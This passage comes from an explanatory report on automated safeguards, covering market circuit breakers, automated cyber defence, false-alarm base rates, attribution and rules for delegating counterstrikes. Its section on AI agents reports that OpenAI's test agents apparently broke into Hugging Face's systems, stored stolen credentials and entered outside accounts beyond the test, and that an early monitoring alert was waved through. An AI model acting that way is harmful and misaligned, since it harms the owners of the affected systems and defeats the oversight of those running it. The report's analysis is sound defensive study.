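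The difference affects which safeguards would help. A call to the White House could have exposed the false post of 2013. In May 2010, someone who doubted the fall in futures and checked share prices in New York would have seen them falling too, because arbitrageurs were carrying the selling from one market to the other. That check would have confirmed the fall, but not that there was a good reason for it. At Knight, better market data would not have helped, because the fault was in how the software carried out its orders.

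## How trading halts work and misfire

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit, whatever the cause. Nobody has to find out first whether a headline is true or which program has gone wrong. This makes the rule fast, but trading stops even when prices fall for a good reason. American markets have several circuit breakers, which halt trading for anywhere from a few seconds to the rest of the day.

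### The brakes and their rules

The oldest is the market-wide circuit breaker, which American exchanges introduced after the crash of 1987. It now stops trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% (Level 3). Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. The law firm Sidley's guide *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that the halts also cover share trading away from the exchanges, so dealers cannot get round them by trading privately.

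These halts need no official's approval, and no exchange can opt out. The SEC can close the markets for longer unless the president objects. To restart, each exchange holds an auction, collecting orders and finding the single price at which the most shares can trade. Stock index futures reopen ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, according to CME Group's *S&P 500 Price Limits*, so share traders can see futures prices for five minutes before their own market reopens.

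Price bands apply to single stocks. A month after the crash of May 2010, the SEC approved a trial scheme that paused trading in a stock once its price had moved too far, but a single mistaken trade could trigger a pause. The bands that replaced it, known as limit up-limit down, prevent trades outside a certain price range.

Suppose trades in a large company's stock have averaged $25.00 over the past five minutes. The band for most such companies is 5% either way, so nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. Heavy selling then uses up the buyers' orders until the lowest asking price is $23.75. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues normally. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock must pause trading for five minutes. It can extend the pause by another five minutes, and then reopens the stock with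 an auction.

The bands follow the five-minute average price, but they move only when it has changed by at least 1%. If the average falls to $24.60, the new band runs from $23.37 to $25.83. If it falls only to $24.80, the band doesn't move. A stock can therefore lose much more than 5% in a day without a pause, as long as it falls slowly. According to the exchanges' LULD Plan website, the bands are 10% for most smaller companies and wider for very cheap shares.

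A stock that reaches a band usually avoids a trading pause. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions on which a stock entered the 15-second waiting period, but only 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine. The committee saw no need to change the bands. However, some of the stocks that avoided a pause might have recovered just as quickly without the bands.

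The futures exchange has a faster halt, called stop logic. It checks for a chain of stop-loss orders, in which each sale would lower the price enough to trigger the next. If the chain would move the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini in May 2010, the software stops matching orders for a few seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. Futures also have overnight price limits. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a two-minute pause after a move of 3.5% within an hour, and an outer limit of 7%, beyond which the price cannot move, though trading stays open. NBC Miami reports that futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly fell to that limit, apparently during the tariff sell-off of April 2025.

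Since July 2011, American rules have required a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they leave the firm and block those that exceed its limits. The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer cannot relax them. A kill switch goes further by cancelling all of a firm's open orders and blocking new ones, and European rules have required one for algorithmic trading since 2018. At Knight Capital, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the orders within about a second. However, a kill switch cannot undo trades, and a firm that uses one may be left holding shares it can no longer sell.

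| Brake | Trigger | Duration | Who can intervene | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | The SEC can keep markets closed for longer | Auctions |
| Price band | Orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes | The listing exchange can extend it | Auction at the listing exchange |
| Futures stop logic | Stop-loss orders would push the price out of range | 5 seconds in May 2010 | The exchange's software can extend it | Matching of the waiting orders |
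| Broker's limit or kill switch | An order exceeds a limit, or staff press the switch | Until the firm lifts it | The firm's risk staff | Staff allow orders again |

### Why five seconds were enough

When stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds on 6 May 2010, the price stopped falling and then recovered. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is crashing, so if the pause helped, it must have done so in some other way.

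After the pause, the largest seller's algorithm sold the fund's remaining 40,000 contracts in roughly six minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price rose.

The change came from the other traders during the five-second pause. According to the regulators' joint report, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased somewhat and "buy-side interest increased". CME Group likewise attributes the change to the chance to enter, revise or cancel orders. Before the pause, anyone who bought risked another price drop a moment later as fast traders passed the same contracts around. During the pause there were no trades, so one sale could not set off another, and buyers' orders could accumulate. Five seconds is also a long time for software, about a million times the margin by which the fastest firms win a race to trade.

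The timing fits this explanation, since the regulators' early slides, published by the SEC (2010), show the rebound starting at the pause. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal. But this was a single event, and the price may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers. CME also had an interest in praising its own software.

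A delay can help by breaking a feedback loop or by giving people time to think. Breaking a loop requires a pause only slightly longer than one cycle of the loop, while people need enough time to find and check the facts. Five seconds was enough to interrupt a loop between trading programs, but it would have been useless to Petrov, who had no loop to interrupt and needed time to weigh the evidence.

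The effect of a pause also depends on who pauses. When individual firms paused on 6 May, sellers had fewer buyers, whereas the exchange's pause stopped buying and selling together. An exchange can do this because every order passes through it. Opposing militaries have no equivalent central point, which is a difficulty for proposals to build circuit breakers into military AI, such as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*.

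### Pauses that hid the price

On the morning of 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy sent American shares sharply lower at the open. The S&P 500 did not fall far enough for a market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in individual securities. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that people buy and sell like shares.

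Such a fund normally trades close to the value of what it owns. If its shares trade at $40 but represent $50 of stocks, a dealer can buy the fund, sell the stocks and make $10 a share. This buying pushes the fund's price back up. But the dealer needs to know the stocks' prices and be able to sell them. That morning, nearly half of the stocks the funds held had not started trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Dealers could not value the funds reliably and stayed away, so the funds' prices fell further and hit their bands. The pauses then stopped trading in the funds as well, which removed more of the prices dealers needed.

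A price recovery could also trigger a pause. When a fund reopened at far too low a price, its new price band was based on that price, so a quick return to the right price could hit the upper limit.

The halts were only one cause of the volatility. InvestmentNews reports that a popular fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index also swung violently, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on schedule, and that 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that, according to the SEC's study, opening procedures and trading rules both made the volatility worse. The exchanges later agreed not to resume trading in a paused stock until the listing exchange had held its auction.

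Here, the aim of breaking feedback conflicted with the aim of giving people time to think. A pause stopped people selling a fund for too little, but it also hid information that buyers needed to see that the price was too low.

### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7%, trading ended for the day. On 4 January the index fell 5%, and the fall reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the fall reached 7% less than two minutes after trading resumed, and the whole trading day lasted about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had caused a "magnet effect".

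The magnet effect is the idea that a halt threshold attracts prices as they approach it. Someone who plans to sell this afternoon and sees a halt coming may sell now, for fear of being unable to sell later. If many people do this, they cause the halt they feared. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalised the argument in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar result with a model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reports that American exchanges raised their thresholds in 1998 partly because they feared that the old ones might spark panic selling.

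The magnet effect is hard to measure because prices usually get close to a threshold on days when they are already moving a lot. Suppose an index is down 6% with an hour of trading left, and trading halts at 7%. If the index moves at random with a standard deviation of 1% an hour, it has a 32% chance of reaching the threshold. If the standard deviation is 2%, the chance is 62%. A researcher who underestimated the day's volatility could easily mistake the more frequent halts for a magnet effect.

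Studies of real markets have found mixed evidence of a magnet effect, in which prices or trading speed up as a limit approaches. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) examined five-minute prices in Taiwan, where a stock could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices sped up towards the upper limit, but the study found only weak evidence of this near the lower one, where panic selling should show up. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York halts of 27 October 1997 and found that trading accelerated as the threshold approached. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain. A Spanish stock that hit its limit went into an auction lasting a few minutes, so a seller who waited had only a short delay. In Taiwan a stock could stay stuck at its limit for the rest of the day. A magnet effect is more plausible when traders expect a longer wait to trade.

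The four American halts of March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, were the first test of the current market-wide rules. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a stockbroker's guide, notes that such a halt had occurred on only one earlier day, in 1997. All four halts in 2020 were Level 1. On three of the days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on 16 March it ended 12% down, but it never fell far enough to trigger a Level 2 halt.

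| Date | First threshold | Second threshold | Time from reopening to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | about 4.5% | about 7% | about 25 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | about 6 minutes |
| China, 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | under 2 minutes |
| United States, March 2020 (four days) | 7% | 13% | not reached |

When the thresholds were close together, the market hit the second one soon after reopening. That fits a magnet effect, but a threshold two points away is also much easier to reach by chance than one six points away. Either explanation is a good reason to leave a wide gap, especially if the second halt closes the market for the day.

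A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and found little sign of a magnet effect. The halts did not stop the decline, which is unsurprising because the pandemic was real. Their calming effect is harder to show, because we can't observe the same days without halts and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures in the same weeks. The four days therefore provide stronger evidence that a circuit breaker with well-spaced thresholds need not start a panic than that it can stop one.

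### A false alarm in the brake

On 3 June 2024 the halt system itself malfunctioned. The Consolidated Tape Association, which combines prices from the American exchanges, began publishing wrong price bands after installing new software. The exchanges use these bands to decide when to halt trading, and healthy stocks appeared to be outside them. The New York Stock Exchange says the faulty bands triggered halts in up to 40 securities, according to Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the halts began shortly before 9:45 a.m. and ended not long after 11, although Fox Business reports that trading resumed shortly before noon.

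While it was causing false alarms in normal stocks, the same fault apparently also let through the kind of trade that the bands exist to stop. Some Berkshire Hathaway shares, worth more than $600,000 each, sold for about $185. The exchange later cancelled those trades.

Some halts that morning might have been correct, and FTF News (2024) quotes the exchange as saying that it was still working out which were erroneous. The exchanges had many sources of prices but only one source of bands for these stocks, so they had no second source to check a band against before it halted trading. A simple check, such as rejecting any band far from the latest trades, might have caught the error.

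The association ended the problem by switching to a backup data centre that still ran the previous version of the software. A backup running the new version would probably have published the same wrong bands.

### Korea's repeated halts

South Korea's market-wide circuit breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the country's main index, the KOSPI, falls at least 8% below the previous close and stays that low for a minute. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker as South Korean Markets Reel* (2026) counts the halt of 7 July as the sixth of the year and the twelfth ever, so only six came before 2026. By 6 November the year's total was ten, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though some outlets reported eleven.

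That day's halt came at 9:03, minutes after the market opened. The index then fell slightly further but stayed less than 9% down, far from the second threshold of 15%, and closed 6% down. International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* reports that two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, account for more than half of the index. This may explain why the halts have become so common. Bad news about two companies can cause an 8% fall, which would be much rarer if hundreds of companies had to fall together.

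Korea also has a measure called a sidecar, which pauses only program trading and is meant almost solely to interrupt feedback. On 7 July it suspended automated sell orders for five minutes at 10:23 a.m. while people continued trading. The market still fell and triggered the full circuit breaker at 1:51 p.m., which suggests that the selling did not depend mainly on programs, or that five minutes was too short. Thailand tried a longer version after its own 8% fall on 4 March 2026. The exchange halted all trading shortly before the lunch break and asked its members to keep program trading off for the rest of the day, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026).

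UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) notes that American funds that own Korean shares can keep trading during a halt in Seoul, and that their prices may drift from the value of those shares. Dealers then face the same problem as in August 2015, because the fund is trading while the shares it owns are halted.

### Brakes for trading at night

Five American exchanges have conditional approval to trade shares from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and are scheduled to start on 6 December 2026, according to *Why 23-Hour Trading Won't Upend Securities Event Studies* (Walia, 2026). Few people trade at those hours, so a modest order can move a price a long way. According to *5 things you should know about*, a guide by the trading firm Optiver, neither the market-wide circuit breaker nor the daytime price bands apply outside normal hours.

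The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for the night. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $100 and falls to $90 by 7:45, it can trade overnight between $72 and $120. Unlike the daytime bands, these stay fixed until morning.

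The listing exchange decides whether to halt a stock that hits a night band; there is no automatic pause. It might do so because, for instance, orders keep arriving outside the band. A halted stock stays closed for the rest of the night, which the SEC argues lets it reopen when more people are trading. But this also makes a mistaken halt much more harmful, and the system relies on staff to act in the middle of the night. Before the plan was final, MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) found that 74% of the members polled wanted price bands in all open hours, but MEMX doubted whether halts would add anything to a fixed band.

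As another safeguard, the night sessions generally accept only limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will take, according to the National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Orders to sell at any price, which led to the one-cent trades of May 2010, will mostly have to wait until morning.

The overnight rules for shares and futures do not match. On a very bad night, S&P 500 futures could reach their 7% limit and stay there while shares in the index kept falling towards 20%. The futures price would then no longer help anyone judge what a fund of those shares was worth. The exchanges have promised to study the first months of overnight trading before proposing permanent rules.

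## Automated response to cyberattack

No central exchange can pause both sides in a cyberattack, so many organisations let software block, isolate or lock out a suspected intruder on their own networks without waiting for a person. Automatically striking back at someone else's computers is a much bigger step, and no government has publicly confirmed taking it.

### From a blocked connection to a counterstrike

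Automated responses differ in how many people they affect and how easily the defender can undo them.

| Response | Who feels it | Undoing a mistake | Use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | Whoever uses that address | Remove the block | Routine and automatic |
| Isolate a computer | The computer's users | Reconnect it | Routine in commercial products |
| Disable an account | One person, on every system they log in to | Restore it, if an administrator still can | Routine in commercial products |
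| Shut down a service | All its customers | Restart it, though the lost business is gone | Usually a person's decision |
| Counterstrike | The owner of a machine elsewhere | Often impossible | Mostly illegal for companies, and secret for governments |

Microsoft's Defender security software includes a typical automated response system. When Defender detects an attack with high confidence, it can cut a computer off from the network or suspend an account. Isolation is time-limited, and the customer's security team can reverse any of these actions, which puts a human on the loop. Other organisations write their own rules, called playbooks, that set which actions follow which events. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a government intelligence and security agency, says playbooks can complement human responders but do not replace them. With a playbook, as with predelegation, someone makes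 the decision before the attack.

Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where two of Defender's detection engines flagged activity on one computer within the same second. The software took 102 seconds to decide to isolate the computer and another 26 to do it, without an analyst's involvement. That should be fast enough to stop the average criminal from spreading to a second machine, but not the fastest criminals. Microsoft sells Defender, however, and chose this success story itself. The two engines' agreement is also only weak corroboration, since both were part of Defender and watched the same computer.

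Microsoft says Defender can also restrict accounts whose passwords an intruder has probably stolen, before anyone has misused them. As with the bombers' engines, the low threshold is easier to justify because staff can reverse the step. But the harm from isolating a machine depends on what it is used for. Isolating an office laptop may waste someone's morning, while isolating the computer that sends test results to a hospital's wards could delay treatment.

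Shutting down a whole service can do more visible harm than the attack. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the pipeline's controls. The pipeline stayed closed for five days, and many filling stations ran out of petrol.

### A thousand false alerts a day

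Suppose a network records a million events a day, such as logins and downloads, and ten of them are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce about ten true alerts and a thousand false ones, so only about one alert in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alert, a day's alerts will take about 84 hours, which is more work than ten people can do in a working day. If software isolated a computer after every alert, it could cut off up to a thousand healthy machines a day.

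*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small site with a couple of dozen users, 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. With a 0.1% rate of false alerts, even a detector that caught every intrusion would produce about 100 false alarms for every two real ones.

To make two-thirds of the alarms real, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. If it then caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of real alarms would fall only from 66% to 58%. The rate of false alerts therefore matters far more than the detection rate in deciding whether anyone can trust an alarm. The same is true in the larger example:

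| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 99% |

Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. Knight Capital's unread emails suggest that staff who are used to false alarms still miss real warnings.

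Microsoft says Defender contains a device or account only when its confidence is at least 99%, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 such actions respond to a real attack. This is a much stronger claim than catching 99% of attacks. In the example above, meeting that standard would require a false-alert rate of about one in ten million. Microsoft says it achieves this by combining signals from computers, accounts and email, and by testing new detectors before using them to trigger automatic action.

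That figure may be accurate, but Microsoft measured it itself and gives no matching figure for the attacks that such a high threshold misses. Even if 99% of automatic actions were correct, 100,000 of them would include about 1,000 mistakes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as correct detections. Such studies would be especially useful for automated response, where each false alarm may disconnect someone.

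### Defences that disabled what they protected

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new file of virus descriptions. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a warning from the American government's computer emergency team, reports that on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 the update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a normal part of Windows, as malicious. McAfee's software quarantined svchost.exe, which made the computer shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. Krebs on Security (2010) reports that some machines restarted repeatedly and others lost their network connection.

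The lost connection made the mistake hard to reverse. Many companies used a central McAfee tool to send updates to all their computers. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that this tool seems to have spread the faulty file faster, but it could not undo the damage because the affected machines were offline. McAfee soon published a correction, but staff had to get it onto those machines some other way.

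In this case, the software raised a false alarm by misclassifying a file, then responded automatically without checking a second source. It could easily have compared the file with a list of Windows' own files.

CrowdStrike's failure of 19 July 2024 began when the company sent new instructions for recognising attacks to Falcon, its security software. According to CrowdStrike, a bug in the program that checked such updates let a faulty one through. When Falcon loaded the update, it tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. The Hacker News (2024) reports that the main cause was a mismatch in the number of inputs the software was handling. The update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a loop of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says that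 about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online ten days later.

Falcon crashed before it could classify anything as malicious, and would have crashed on a computer with nothing suspicious on it, so the crash was not a false alarm. A higher alarm threshold or a second sensor would not have helped, and there was no response for a person to approve. The fault was in how CrowdStrike tested and distributed the update. Its staff had some reason to trust that process, because earlier updates of the same kind had worked in March and April.

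The remedy was therefore different too. Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update* reports that CrowdStrike planned to release updates in stages. If the first stage had reached 1% of the computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Staged release would also have limited the damage from McAfee's error, because a wrong classification does more harm when every computer receives it at once.

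### Using a defence against its owner

An attacker who knows how a defence reacts can trigger it on purpose. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock her out by entering wrong passwords.

CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a test by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Enriquez simulated an attack on a test network with 18 accounts. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, and nobody could use the network's central login system any more. A test on a small laboratory network cannot show how often this would work against a large company, but it shows that an attacker can cause an automatic defence to lock users out of the network it protects.

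It also weakens the assurance that staff can undo every action. If the software has disabled their accounts, they need another way into the system, just as McAfee's customers needed a way to reach computers that were offline.

Organisations can exempt administrators from automatic lockouts. Microsoft allows this but does not recommend it, because exemptions weaken the protection and intruders want administrators' accounts most. A separate emergency account seems a better compromise, with its password kept offline and an alert whenever anyone uses it. Microsoft declined to comment on Enriquez's paper, but told CSO Online that turning off automatic disruption would substantially increase the risk, because even a few extra minutes can help an attacker.

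Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025. An employee entered a password on a fake website, and Defender disabled the account, forced a password change and restricted logins on several machines. Security analysts did not realise that their own software had done this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in senior staff. Defender had responded correctly to a real intrusion, but its response caused a false alarm about a larger one.

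### Finding the attacker

Defenders can isolate their own computers without knowing who attacked them. A counterstrike needs a target, so defenders must first establish who carried out the attack (attribution).

A missile's path is good evidence of where it was launched, but a network connection identifies only the last machine it passed through. Suppose a criminal takes over a school's server in another country and uses it to attack a bank. The bank's records show the school's address, so automatic retaliation by the bank would hit the school. The school's records may show the criminal, or only another hijacked machine in a third country.

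Spoofing means making a cyberattack appear to come from someone else. Attackers can use machines in another country, copy a rival's tools or leave misleading traces in their code. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code pointed to North Korean hackers, but researchers found that the attackers had planted a forged clue. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A program that matched code to known groups and struck back at once could have retaliated against North Korea.

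Attributing an attack reliably requires corroboration from a source that the attacker could not also have faked, such as intercepted messages or another victim's records. Collecting it takes time. Recording everything in advance would save some of that time, but a congressional subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction was impractical and probably unconstitutional, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*.

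### Snowden's claim about MonsterMind

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) who had leaked many of its secret documents the year before. Snowden said that the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, was developing a program called MonsterMind. According to Zetter (2014), the program would search records of network traffic for foreign attacks and block them automatically, and it could also launch retaliatory strikes.

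Snowden worried about spoofing. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and then "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would have to intercept almost all private communications entering the United States to find the attacks. Even that surveillance might not have prevented such a mistake, because traffic arriving from Russia would not show who was controlling the Russian computer.

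The American government has never publicly confirmed that MonsterMind existed, and the NSA declined to comment on the report. SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* says *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked documents, while The Christian Science Monitor describes the report as based on interviews. Zetter called the details "scant". Automatic blocking would be a fairly ordinary defence on a national scale, so the claim of automatic retaliation matters most here.

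The NSA was publicly interested in automated defence. In *Active Cyber Defense*, two of its employees, Herring and Willett, proposed linking security tools so that the tools could respond in "cyber-relevant time". They present this as defence, separate from cyber attack, so the paper makes Snowden's account of automatic blocking more plausible but is not evidence of automatic retaliation.

### AI agents on both sides

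The case for automation has become stronger as attackers have automated too. The SANS Institute estimates that AI systems carry out two stages of an attack, gaining higher privileges and spreading to other machines, about 47 times faster than human benchmarks. It derived the figure from several groups' research and publishes it alongside its own training for security teams. A whole attack, which includes other stages, would not necessarily be 47 times faster.

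In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 recorded events. Most of the agents' actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). But an agent can try thousands of approaches without tiring, and only a few need to work.

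Hugging Face also used a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped flag the intrusion. Other AI agents then reconstructed the attack in hours, which the company says would usually have taken days. Stopping the attack still took two days from detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The attacking agents had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that at least part of the delay was between the alert and the human response, where automatic isolation could have helped.

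The investigators also set off a different kind of false alarm when they first tried commercial AI models, including models from the American company Anthropic. Safety filters blocked much of the work because the records contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A defence that depends on another company's AI can therefore fail during an attack if that company's filter blocks the defender.

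### Whom a counterstrike would have hit

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible or which AI model the attacker had used, and it reported the case to the police. Four days later it emerged that the agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills.

OpenAI did not initially know about its own role either. According to its technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An alert inside OpenAI on 19 July exposed unexpected behaviour by its test agents, but at first nobody connected this to the intrusion. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials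 after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the same account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

Two organisations made the attribution by comparing records that neither could have fully interpreted alone. An earlier opportunity was missed on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported unusual activity in a test of the same kind. Staff correctly traced the activity to the test but advised that it need not be stopped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

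If Hugging Face had used software that immediately struck back at the machines attacking it, the software would probably have hit a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, that had no part in the attack. The agents had launched the main attack through a program that this customer had left open to the public. Forlini reports that OpenAI's models also broke into four accounts on four public services, so other bystanders were at risk too. Hitting one of these relays might have slowed the agents briefly, but they were running on OpenAI's computers and could have moved to another.

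A counterstrike could also have destroyed evidence. The credentials that linked the two investigations were in files preserved from one of the outside accounts. If Hugging Face had wiped that account on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise its own agents.

Even a perfectly aimed counterstrike would have hit a company whose security staff did not know their agents were attacking anyone. The threat of retaliation cannot deter people who are unaware of the attack. A telephone call to OpenAI would have been safer and probably more effective. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. If the agents had belonged to a company in a rival country, an automatic strike could have started an international dispute over a test gone wrong.

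Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose it was. OpenAI acknowledges that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies began working together. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, all within its own network.

The case is unusual because the source came forward and shared its records, which a hostile government would not do. An intelligence agency might see traffic that a private company cannot, and identify some attackers faster. But a counterstrike within seconds would still have been based on little more than the address of the last machine the traffic passed through.

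### What governments allow

Governments encourage automated defence within an organisation's own network, with some warnings. According to ContraForce's *How MSSPs Can Implement the New CISA Guidance for SIEM and SOAR*, the official guidance of 2025 tells organisations to make sure the software acts only on real incidents and does not hinder human responders. A badly configured system may mistake normal behaviour for an attack and isolate the systems involved.

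The law is much stricter about private counterstrikes. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims who hack back. It does exempt authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. Bills introduced in 2017 and 2019 would have let companies enter an attacker's network under certain conditions, but Congress passed neither.

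The rules for American military counterstrikes are harder to assess because many are secret. A 2018 presidential memorandum gave the Defense Department more freedom to carry out cyber operations, but the government did not publish the text. The Pentagon's public directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers a drone that chooses its own targets but does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as a program that chooses which foreign server to disable. Other rules may still restrict such a program.

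Japan has been more open about its rules. A law passed in May 2025 allows the police and the armed forces to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation first, which gives officials time to check whose server it is.

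## Rules proposed for delegating cyber response

Many organisations already let software block or isolate suspected intruders on their own networks, while counterstrikes remain mostly illegal or secret. Researchers and officials disagree about how much more of the response to delegate to software, and under what limits.

### The case for letting software decide

The strongest reason to delegate is that attackers can now operate with little human involvement. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for network defence by AI agents, cites a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025. An AI system did 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty targets, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points. Defenders have automated detection and simple responses, but people still make the larger decisions. A company that requires approval before isolating each machine may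 need more human decisions than the attacker does.

Staff may also be unavailable. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) describes a lasting shortage of security experts, and attackers can choose to strike on a weekend, when fewer staff are likely to be working.

Most defensive actions also require few resources and are easy to undo. An analyst who leaves a Saturday alert until Monday is choosing to let a possible intruder stay connected for two days.

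A human on the loop can still correct the software. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) compares software and human analysts to fast and slow thinking, with the software reacting reflexively while the analysts work from a fuller picture.

### What Feaver and Geers recommend

Feaver and Geers accept much of this argument but draw a narrower conclusion. When they wrote, antivirus companies were collecting over 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, so nobody could describe the next attack precisely in advance. Cyber predelegation would therefore need looser conditions than nuclear predelegation, and would have to give authority to people further down the chain of command. Both changes make political leaders less likely to accept it.

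The authority is much easier to grant if it covers only defence, because defenders do not need to know who attacked them. In 2008 the Pentagon found malicious code on the networks of US Central Command, including classified ones. It never established for certain who was responsible, but it knew the code had arrived on a USB flash drive, so it banned flash drives worldwide. Feaver and Geers add that predelegation may not be necessary for defence, because system administrators are already authorised to protect their networks.

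Outside the defender's own network, they would normally keep people involved. Taking down a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller, usually requires evidence and court orders. But they leave an exception for a grave attack from abroad when the foreign government will not help or there is no time to ask. They suggest these limits:

- The military may block an attack without knowing who is behind it, but needs to know before any significant retaliation.
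- Forces pursuing an attacker may not damage data or computers unless there is no other way to stop a grievous attack on the United States.
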